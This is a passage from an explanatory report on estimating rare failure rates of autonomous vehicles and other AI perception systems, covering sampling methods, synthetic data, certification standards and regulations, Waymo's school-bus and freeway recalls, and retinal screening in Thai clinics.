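Another answer is to count whatever the test has not explored as a possible failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for ordinary software with a tool that divides the possible inputs into regions, proves how the program behaves in some of them and samples others. The tool adds the probability of any unresolved region to the error bound. In the braking example, leaving out wet nights would add 10 in 100,000 to the estimate of 2, giving an upper limit of 12, safely above the true rate. The tool needs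 a known input distribution and program logic that a solver can analyse, so it can't be applied directly to a camera-based detector.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a pedestrian collision, the stages could be passing within 5 metres, then 2 metres, then half a metre, and finally contact. If F₁ to F_L are these nested events and F_L is the failure, then

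P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_L given F_L₋₁)

The tester starts with random runs and keeps the tenth that came closest to failing. The tester then makes small random changes to these runs, keeping only changes that stay within the current stage and accepting them at rates that preserve the true mix of situations. The closest tenth of the new runs starts the next stage. Multiplying the probabilities of five stages, each 1 in 10, gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that this takes about 100,000 samples, or 20,000 per stage, compared with 10 million for random sampling at 10% precision.

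The method needs a score for how close a run came to failing. Distance works for collisions, but an image classifier has no obvious equivalent. SCARCE therefore trains a network to place failures and successes in different regions of a feature space, then scores each input by how close it is to known failures.

Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST. They used a million random alterations of each digit to establish the true failure rates, which averaged about 4 in 1,000. SCARCE's estimates were within about 1 in 100,000 of the true rates on average, while a traditional version of subset simulation overestimated the average rate by a factor of 2.4. This is good evidence that SCARCE is accurate, but failures that occur 4 times in 1,000 are not rare. Random sampling could measure that rate to within 10% in about 25,000 runs, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate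 the hundredfold saving.

SCARCE's theoretical guarantee is also only that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times too high. A safety claim needs a limit on how far the estimate can be too low, which the guarantee doesn't provide. An unknown kind of failure may lie far from the known ones in the feature space, in which case the chain never moves towards it. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, practitioners already use subset simulation but find it hard to apply when describing a scene takes many variables.

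### A braking system that almost never crashes

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, estimated how often an automatic braking system would crash because its detector missed the car ahead. Simulated camera images didn't look enough like real ones, so they replaced the detector with a perception error model, a small network that predicts how likely the detector is to detect an object from facts such as its type, its position and how much of it is hidden. They trained the network on the real detector's results for 37,498 objects in KITTI's photographs.

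In the simulation, the two cars start 15 metres apart at 70 km/h, and the front car eventually brakes hard. A run counts as a crash if the gap falls below 2 metres. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared random sampling with two forms of importance sampling. The simple version gave the detector a 50% chance of missing the car in every frame. The adaptive version ran ten rounds of 100 simulations. With each round, it increased the probability of misses like those in the riskiest runs. It learned to lower the detection rate only when the cars were close enough for a miss to matter.

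| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| 50% misses | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Adaptive | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The simple version produced more crashes, but they involved long runs of misses that would almost never happen. It left out the more likely crashes, so its estimate was lower by a factor of about 10³³. The standard error did not reveal this problem, because it was only 18% of the estimate.

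The adaptive estimate is more believable as a crash rate for this model, but not for a real car. The model treats the detector's misses in successive frames as independent, given the listed facts about the object. If one car in a billion had a shape that the detector never recognised, the crash probability would be about 10⁻⁹, or 200,000 times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections, all of which can hide a car for many frames in a row.

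### Making the surrounding traffic more dangerous

Importance sampling can also control how other drivers behave in a simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used recorded driving to simulate normal traffic, then trained a network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. They trained it only on the moments when a crash was possible, skipping more than 99% of the time steps.

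On a simulated two-lane motorway, the vehicle crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million 400-metre drives in normal traffic, and in 3.2 of every 1,000 in the more dangerous traffic. After weighting, the second rate agreed with the first. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives on average in the more dangerous traffic, compared with 190 million in normal traffic.

Feng and colleagues could check this because they also simulated 234 million drives in normal traffic. The check mattered because another way of training the network produced many crashes but underestimated their true rate. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. They calculated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests at each track. That is too many to run with a real car, so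 the track results have no comparable check.

The experiment varied traffic and road layout but not weather. The crash rate also depends on how often real drivers make the dangerous manoeuvres. If the recordings understate a manoeuvre's frequency by a factor of ten, the weighted estimate understates its contribution to the crash rate by the same factor.

### Searching for failures without estimating a rate

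Developers often want examples of failures to fix, which they can find without weights. Adaptive stress testing trains a program by rewarding it for causing collisions with disturbances that are as likely as possible. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the software that drives a Torc Robotics truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of its position.

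Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the runs that came closest to a collision. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

The 94.6% figure measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash. The random runs put an upper limit on the crash rate of about 1.5 in 1,000 cut-ins at 95% confidence, if the position errors are realistic. The method that found fewer collisions may be more useful to a developer, because its collisions were more varied and its errors were about as likely as random ones. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat similar patterns with much less likely errors. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to stop.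 Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software, which engineers can try to fix.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets (2026)* notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. They may find one weakness repeatedly and miss another.

### Generated video of rare objects

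Simulators used to need an artist or engineer to model each object. A driving world model instead learns from recorded video and generates new video from instructions. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces matching video for up to ten cameras, along with lidar scans. A user specifies where each object should be and what it should look like, in words or with a picture.

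They tested it on trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. Their hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of such trucks. General training did not guarantee good control over objects this rare, so they adapted the model using a few real clips mixed with ordinary driving. They then generated 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones to train a detector. The detector's recall on tree-carrying trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary objects stayed the same.

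This is a large gain, but the test had only 99 labelled boxes. If these came from the same few clips, they show only a handful of trucks, and the generator may have trained on some of them. A stronger test would use trucks the generator had never seen. It would also include a detector trained on repeated copies of the real clips, to show how much the generated variety adds.

Generated data can also fill in missing camera views. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took video of rare events from a single front camera and generated the side and rear views that many driving models need. They trained the path planner Alpamayo R1 on the resulting data and tested it on 53 rare events in a simulator.

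| Additional training data | Average driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.534 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 |
| Rare events with generated views | 0.748 |
| Rare events with real views | 0.764 |

Generated views improved the model nearly as much as real ones, but random drives also produced most of the improvement over the original model. Adding generated views based on Waymo's recordings left the average score at 0.748 and lowered the score at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of intersections in Waymo's data where people or traffic cones direct the cars.

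### Testing the gap between synthetic and real images

Most measures of this gap compare appearance. Cheng and colleagues report the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from real and generated images. Their model scored 34.8, better than the 41.7 of an earlier model. A low distance means the two collections have similar features overall, but a detector may still fail on different kinds of images in each.

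They also had an AI model answer the same questions about real and generated video. It answered that the object was of the requested type for 95.4% of real objects and 90.6% of generated ones. If a requested pedestrian is missing or unrecognisable in 5% of a test's images, those images limit the failure rate the test can confirm, just as wrong labels do.

Training on synthetic images and testing on real ones, as in the tree-truck experiment, shows whether the images are useful for training, but not whether they are reliable as test data. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that a simulation doesn't have to look real if the perception system makes the same errors in simulation as it would in reality. A tester could check this by recreating recorded scenes in the simulator and comparing the detector's errors scene by scene. For example, the detector might miss 50 pedestrians in 1,000 real scenes and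 50 in the synthetic copies. If only five of those pedestrians are the same, the simulator is a poor guide to which situations are dangerous, even though the miss rates match.

### What the simulator leaves out

Simulation is the only practical source of many dangerous scenes. Nobody can ask a child to run in front of a moving car, and a company that finds fewer than five tree-carrying trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours would take too long to record a thousand. The usual objection is that a simulator contains only what its makers thought of, and a world model can produce only what it can build from its training data and instructions, so someone still has to know that trucks can carry trees. Generated side views have a related limit. The model has to fill in whatever the front camera didn't capture, and it may leave out a pedestrian who was really there.

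This objection matters little for a search for failures but much more for an estimated rate. In a search, developers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on a test track or look for similar cases in recordings, and one real fault can justify the whole effort. To estimate a rate, the tester has to add to the simulated limit the share of operation that the simulator omits, even if the simulator is perfectly accurate for everything it contains. If a team simulates every kind of scene it has recorded and the Good–Turing estimate for new kinds is 0.2%, a simulated limit of 1 in a million becomes about 2,001 in a million. Ten times as many simulations would barely change that figure, so the team would do better to spend the money on recording more of the operating domain.

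## How standards and regulators use datasets in certification

Certification is a formal decision by an authority or appointed assessor that a product meets set requirements. Under the main frameworks for cars, aircraft and medical devices, a score on ImageNet, COCO or another public benchmark does not count as proof of safety. Regulators set numbers for accidents, failures of a whole system, or how a vehicle must behave in a defined situation. The manufacturer has to work out what requirements those numbers imply for a perception system and its test data.

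### What public datasets are used for

The closest thing to an official public benchmark is used to test heart monitors. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, available since 1980, has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, with every heartbeat labelled. An American standard, ANSI/AAMI EC57, specifies that software for analysing heart rhythms should be tested on this and several other databases, and how to count the errors. It does not set a passing score. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recognises the standard, so manufacturers can cite it in their applications.

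The results make two products easy to compare, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. If the software made no serious error on any of the 47 people, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in no more than about 6% of patients. Developers can also download the recordings and tune their software to them.

Public image datasets usually enter a product through pretraining. The assessor judges the finished model, so a gap in ImageNet matters only if it leaves a weakness that later training doesn't repair. But if the test set is also made from public images, the model may have already seen some of its images during pretraining.

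Developers also use leaderboards to choose between designs, and can cite them in a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) to explain the choice. Public data provide the strongest evidence when a system does badly on them. If a braking system's detector keeps missing people in a public dataset of snowy streets, the maker has to fix the detector, restrict where the system operates or explain why those images don't matter. A good score on the same images is much weaker evidence, because they come from different roads than the ones where the system will be used.

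### Road vehicles

A car can miss a pedestrian even when every part of it works as designed. ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard from 2022, covers this kind of danger, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of kilometres without a failure. The standard explains how to do this but does not set the values.

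ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to machine learning. Hawkins's stop-sign example follows it. According to ISO, it covers safety-related systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is voluntary, and it is provisional because ISO has to turn a document of this type into a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

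*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the life cycle that ISO/PAS 8800 sets out for a dataset. A team writes requirements for the dataset, designs it, then collects and labels the data. Next, the team verifies the dataset by checking it against the requirements, and validates it by checking whether it suits its intended use. A dataset without fog can pass verification if nobody wrote fog into the requirements, so validation has to catch the omission. After release, the team updates the data as roads and vehicles change.

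During the first three stages, the team also carries out a safety analysis to find ways the data could make the system dangerous. Each problem it finds becomes a new requirement. To help with this analysis, ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties of a safe dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

Completeness means that the data cover the operating domain, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances, and that the metadata are filled in. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a dataset with no night images for a system meant to work at night. Most of ImageNet would fail the metadata requirement, which is part of the definition because nobody can show that a dataset includes night images without a record of the lighting.

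Independence means no leakage between datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues consider it violated when all the data come from the same streets, weather and traffic. This criterion is too strict for a shuttle on a fixed loop, so the shuttle's team has to interpret independence for its own operating domain.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a minimum for completeness or independence. Abbaspour and colleagues want developers to turn each property into a measurable target and trace it back to a safety requirement. For completeness, one target could be the 299 independent wheelchair users needed to show recall above 99%.

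UN rules contain firmer numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Multiplying the limit by v turns it into a gap between the cars. The first term becomes v²/(2 × 6), the distance the car closes while braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second becomes 0.35v, the distance it closes during a delay before braking. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The manufacturer has to meet this requirement on a test track, however many images of cut-ins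 its detector has seen. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety documents.

A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting an overall safety target. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria, but a footnote gives 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at 50 km/h. No manufacturer can do that before launch, so approval has to be based on an argument that combines many kinds of evidence.

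In January 2026, UN experts finished drafting a broader regulation on automated driving, with a vote planned for June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, track and road tests, and monitoring once vehicles are in service. It does not prescribe a dataset or a benchmark score.

### Aviation

Europe has no binding rules specifically for data in airborne machine learning. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second will adapt the general requirements to individual fields of aviation. In *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the plan for this work, EASA also promises official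 examples of how to comply.

In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends the first proposal to systems that operate with nobody present and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments closed in August, and the guidance isn't law.

EASA (2026) summarised its expectations for data in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. Applicants should explain how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and why the data are representative. They need evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and have to link it to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence should grow with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. MLEAP found no consistent way to judge whether a dataset matches the real world, so applicants still have to argue this case by case.

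A software tool may need no formal approval if people fully and independently check its output, but it does need approval if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output. If this rule were applied to datasets, a team that uses a model to label its test images would have to check the labels or show that the model is trustworthy.

Under European and American guidance for large aircraft, a failure condition likely to destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This limit, the best known in aviation, applies to whole systems. It still applies when a system uses AI, because EASA insists that AI can't lower safety expectations. Demonstrating compliance by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. An applicant can avoid that much testing by giving the machine learning part a less critical job, or by adding a conventional system that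 catches its mistakes. Pai's sign detector had a limit of 2 misses in 10,000 taxi operations because missing a sign has less severe consequences.

The industry groups SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, are also writing a joint standard for models that finish learning before they are installed. It is called ARP6983, or ED-324 in Europe. As with older aviation software standards, developers meet a list of objectives and keep records to prove it. The standard covers data requirements, collection and preparation, the division into training, validation and test sets, and checks on the result. The safety assessment sets the performance target. A standard like this has legal weight only once an authority accepts it as a way to comply with the rules.

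### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is broader than any of these frameworks, as its Article 10 covers the data for all high-risk systems. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) sets out the wording. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose. Developers have to account for where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assumed, and which gaps remain. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system.

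Article 10 does not set a permitted share of wrong labels or a minimum number of rare cases. It also calls for data that are both representative and complete. These aims conflict within a single dataset, but the article allows developers to meet them with a combination of datasets, such as a random sample of real operation and a second set enriched with rare cases.

A public benchmark would be a poor choice as the only test set under Article 10, because many benchmarks come from another country and their builders seldom recorded how they selected each image. A developer could still use one alongside other datasets.

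These duties don't apply yet. Under an amendment adopted in May 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (European Parliament research service, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* gives safety components in transport infrastructure and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

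Article 10 will affect cars, trains and aircraft only indirectly. They remain under the laws of their own sectors, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this part of the Act.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn Article 10's general requirements into criteria an assessor can check. If a developer follows one, authorities assume the system complies with the matching part of the Act, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

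CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason for the postponement. According to the European Parliament, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from the Luxembourg government, showed the data standard, prEN 18284, still under development in July. The standard on evaluating computer vision, prEN 18281, was also unfinished.

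The data standard will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The published scope does not mention passing scores. Davenport, who leads the working group, showed an outline from June 2025 with a section on the "semantic independence of testing data". This presumably means that test images must differ from training images in what they show as well as in their pixels. If so, a photograph of a junction could not be used for testing if another photograph of it, taken on a different day, was in the training set, even though software that looks for exact copies would not flag the pair.

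The wording of that section could determine whether a company needs to film new streets, and the standards bodies are in a hurry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip its final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then wait for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

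### Test data that developers never see

Makers bring most AI medical devices to market in the United States by showing that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. Shared test data support this kind of comparison much better than an absolute limit on failures. The FDA still reviews each product on evidence for its own intended use, and a leaderboard position can't replace that evidence.

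The FDA's guidance on software that helps radiologists find disease in images also gives detailed advice on reusing test data. Like its other guidance, this isn't binding. It advises companies that want to reuse test cases to let their developers see only summary results. It also advises them to draw the cases at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, limit how often they use each case, log who has had access, and retire images from outdated equipment. These measures address the overuse that Hardt and Recht analysed for ImageNet and the ageing of a sealed test set.

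A small company may not have data from enough patients to do this alone. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which American radiology and medical physics societies set up with public money in 2020, keeps a shared collection that can help. About 80% of its data are open to researchers, and the other 20% are sequestered, or held back for independent tests.

Baughan and colleagues described in 2023 how MIDRC divides the data into an open part and a sequestered part. The method groups patients with the same combination of traits, such as age, sex, race, COVID-19 status and type of scan, then assigns patients from each group to one part or the other. The two parts therefore have nearly the same mix of people. Because the method assigns patients rather than individual scans, all of a person's scans stay in the same part.

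This arrangement protects against tuning a model to the test, which a dataset with published labels can't do. It gives weaker evidence about how a model would perform at a new hospital, because the open and hidden images come from the same stream of contributions and may come from the same scanners. To test for the kind of drop in performance that models showed at Camelyon17's new hospital, MIDRC would have to keep all the images from some hospitals out of the open collection. A regulator could run a similar collection for driving, with whole cities held back, though cameras on different cars would record those cities differently.

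### TÜV Austria's audit catalogue

TÜV Austria, a private testing and certification company, centres its audits on a statistical test. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes its audit catalogue, which the company has developed since 2019 with researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. An applicant needs a precise statistical definition of the domain where the system will be used, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a test of whether the system meets those levels on independent samples from that domain.

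Suppose a company wants to certify a camera that warns forklift drivers about people in a warehouse, and the risk analysis permits one miss in 1,000. The company has to specify which warehouses, shifts and cameras the claim covers so that testers can draw a random sample from them. The camera would then need to detect about 3,000 independently sampled people without a miss. COCO contains far more than 3,000 people, but they can't be used for this test because they aren't a random sample from those warehouses.

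In real audits, the team found leaked test data, vague definitions of the domain, neglected biases and no checks for changes after release. Two of these problems would make even a high test score meaningless. The catalogue turns duties in the AI Act into specific criteria, but passing the audit gives no presumption of conformity. Schweighofer and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that no detailed official scheme existed.

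### The data argument, link by link

Test data support one part of the argument in a safety case, and the other parts need their own support. The argument for a pedestrian detector could run as follows.

| Claim | Support | What a public benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted rate of harm is acceptable | Judgement | Nothing |
| A detector that misses at most a share p of pedestrians keeps the car within that rate | Calculation, plus judgement about whether misses cluster | Nothing |
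| The listed attributes describe the operating domain | Judgement | Ideas for the list |
| The test data contain enough examples of each condition | Measurement | Extra examples, if it records the attributes |
| The mix of conditions in operation is known | Measurement for common conditions, mostly judgement for the rarest | Usually nothing |
| The labels are accurate enough | Measurement on a relabelled sample | Sometimes an existing audit |
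| The test data are independent of the training data | Measurement of copies and locations, judgement about what counts as too similar | Little, if the images are public |
| The detector misses no more than p on this mix | Measurement | A result for a different mix |
| Conditions in service will stay like those in the test | Judgement at launch, measurement later | Nothing |

A leaderboard fills in only the second-last row of the table, and it does so for the wrong mix of cases. SMIRK's developers could do better because they published their safety argument along with the data. They stated that the system was for pedestrians within 80 metres, so a reader can tell that most of the misses in the second test were outside that range.

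Assessors can combine the measured links statistically. If four of them each hold with 95% confidence, all four hold together with at least 80% confidence. There is no similar calculation for the judgements. An assessor who is "fairly sure" that the list of attributes is complete can't turn this into a percentage, and testing on more images of the listed conditions won't make the list more complete.

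Assessors can still make a judgement easier to challenge. They can ask a second team to list the attributes independently before seeing the first team's list, and they can have the developer state what finding would prove the claim wrong. For the list of attributes, that finding could be a serious failure caused by an unlisted condition.

### Whether regulators should set fixed thresholds

ISO/PAS 8800 avoids detailed requirements because, according to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast for one document to specify what process or product would make the remaining risk acceptable. ISO therefore asks for an argument specific to each project. EASA's rule that evidence should match the risk leads to the same result.

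The taxiway detector shows why a single threshold would work badly. If every detector needed a recall of 99%, Pai's would fail even though 90% is enough for its job. A braking system could pass with 99.5% while missing nearly everyone who steps out from the side. A threshold on a named public dataset would also give companies a strong reason to tune their models to that dataset.

Critics reply that flexibility lets weak evidence through. Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter, who come from the same Austrian collaboration as the audit catalogue, argued this in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). They accused the drafters of the AI Act and its standards of treating real guarantees of performance as unrealistic, and warned that certificates without them would create an illusion of trust. They wanted every assessment to centre on a compulsory statistical test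 on random samples. Some of the critics sell such audits and so have a commercial interest, but their statistical point still holds.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because neither wants one threshold for every application. The critics want a threshold for each application and a valid test of it. ISO's approach permits this, but it also lets a manufacturer choose a convenient limit and use argument in place of missing data. However, random sampling is a practical way to test a limit of 1 in 1,000 but not a limit of one death in 10 million hours, so a compulsory test could never be the only evidence that a car is safe.

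A regulator could require the test without setting a passing score. Each applicant would have to publish the maximum failure rate it claims, how it sampled the test cases, how many of them were independent, and which conditions it left out. An assessor could then identify and reject a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 that is based on only 5,000 images.

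## What real operation reveals that the test data missed

Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. On 22 September, one of them approached a school bus in Atlanta with its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign that tells traffic to wait, extended. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off.

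### School buses before and after the fix

A local television station broadcast a video of the Atlanta car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident. But the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought it very likely that there had been others. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

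On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, the formal notice of a safety defect, for 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo had already corrected the fault with an update that reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

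By this account, the cars had stopped, or were stopping, for the bus before they made the error. The filing doesn't list the perception system or a dataset as a cause, and a benchmark of school bus photographs would probably not have revealed the fault. Tests of the previous software would not have revealed it either, because the behaviour first appeared with the August release.

The incidents continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The investigators have not yet determined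 the probable cause, but a person's wrong answer is a different problem from the one Waymo described in December.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, where the regulator writes that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. A citation requires somebody to record and report the incident, so the lack of citations doesn't show that there were no incidents.

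The incidents after the fix show that the problem continued, but not that it was as frequent as before, and the query is not a finding that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and up to 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. Even if the fix cut the weekly number of incidents by two thirds, the total after it could be higher than the total before, because 35 weeks at the reduced rate would produce as many incidents as about 12 weeks at the old one. To work out whether the cars improved, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses they encountered in each period.

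### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo filed another recall in June 2026, for 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to the filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, so this time a failure of perception may have been part of the cause.

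The 13 events fell on only three days. They are far from independent, since every car in a fleet runs much the same software, and a closure that confuses one car can confuse the next. Human drivers also misread signs, but one driver's error isn't copied to thousands of other cars.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless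 vehicles in late November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy.

### A good average with repeated failures

Waymo's crash record over the same years is very good. Waymo publishes a comparison between the crashes its cars had and the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It covers 271 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates the human figure from the average crash rate of human drivers in those areas, and counts its own cars' crashes whoever was at fault.

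By this method, Waymo's cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. The cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

This is the company's own analysis, and it may reveal little about freeways, since an older version of Waymo's page specifies that the human rates are for surface streets. But the independent study that TechSpot covered, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a large advantage when it compared Waymo's driving from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and years. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo's cars crashed more often than people did.

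The school bus incidents hardly affect this record. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, however close it came to a child. Even collisions might not change the overall result much. If Waymo's cars had caused ten more serious crashes, all at school buses, the total would be about 13 instead of the expected 58, and the company could still report 78% fewer than human drivers. Passengers could reasonably find that reassuring while parents in Austin still had good reason to worry about school buses.

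The relevant figure for the parents is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drives past. The public filings don't give the number of encounters, so nobody outside the company can calculate this share or compare it with the share for human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, ran into a different problem. In earlier tests on retinal photographs, it detected more than 90% of diseased eyes (its sensitivity) and cleared more than 90% of healthy ones (its specificity), about as good as a specialist. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported what happened when nurses used it in 11 clinics in Thailand.

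In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Few of the clinics had a room that staff could darken to widen patients' pupils and get a clearer picture. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist, often at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections also delayed the results.

Refusing to grade a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but the earlier accuracy figures described only photographs the system would accept. If the disease is equally common in accepted and rejected images, a system that detects 90% of cases in the 79% of images it accepts finds only about 71% of all cases. Finding the cases in rejected images depends on whether patients make the second trip. Likewise, if a camera-based driving system hands over control whenever an image is too dark, a test on usable images doesn't count the handovers.

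Developers might have predicted the rejections by testing on a more varied set of photographs, but this would not have shown them how far patients had to travel. Beede and colleagues learned that by visiting the clinics and talking to nurses.

### How a field case gets into the dataset

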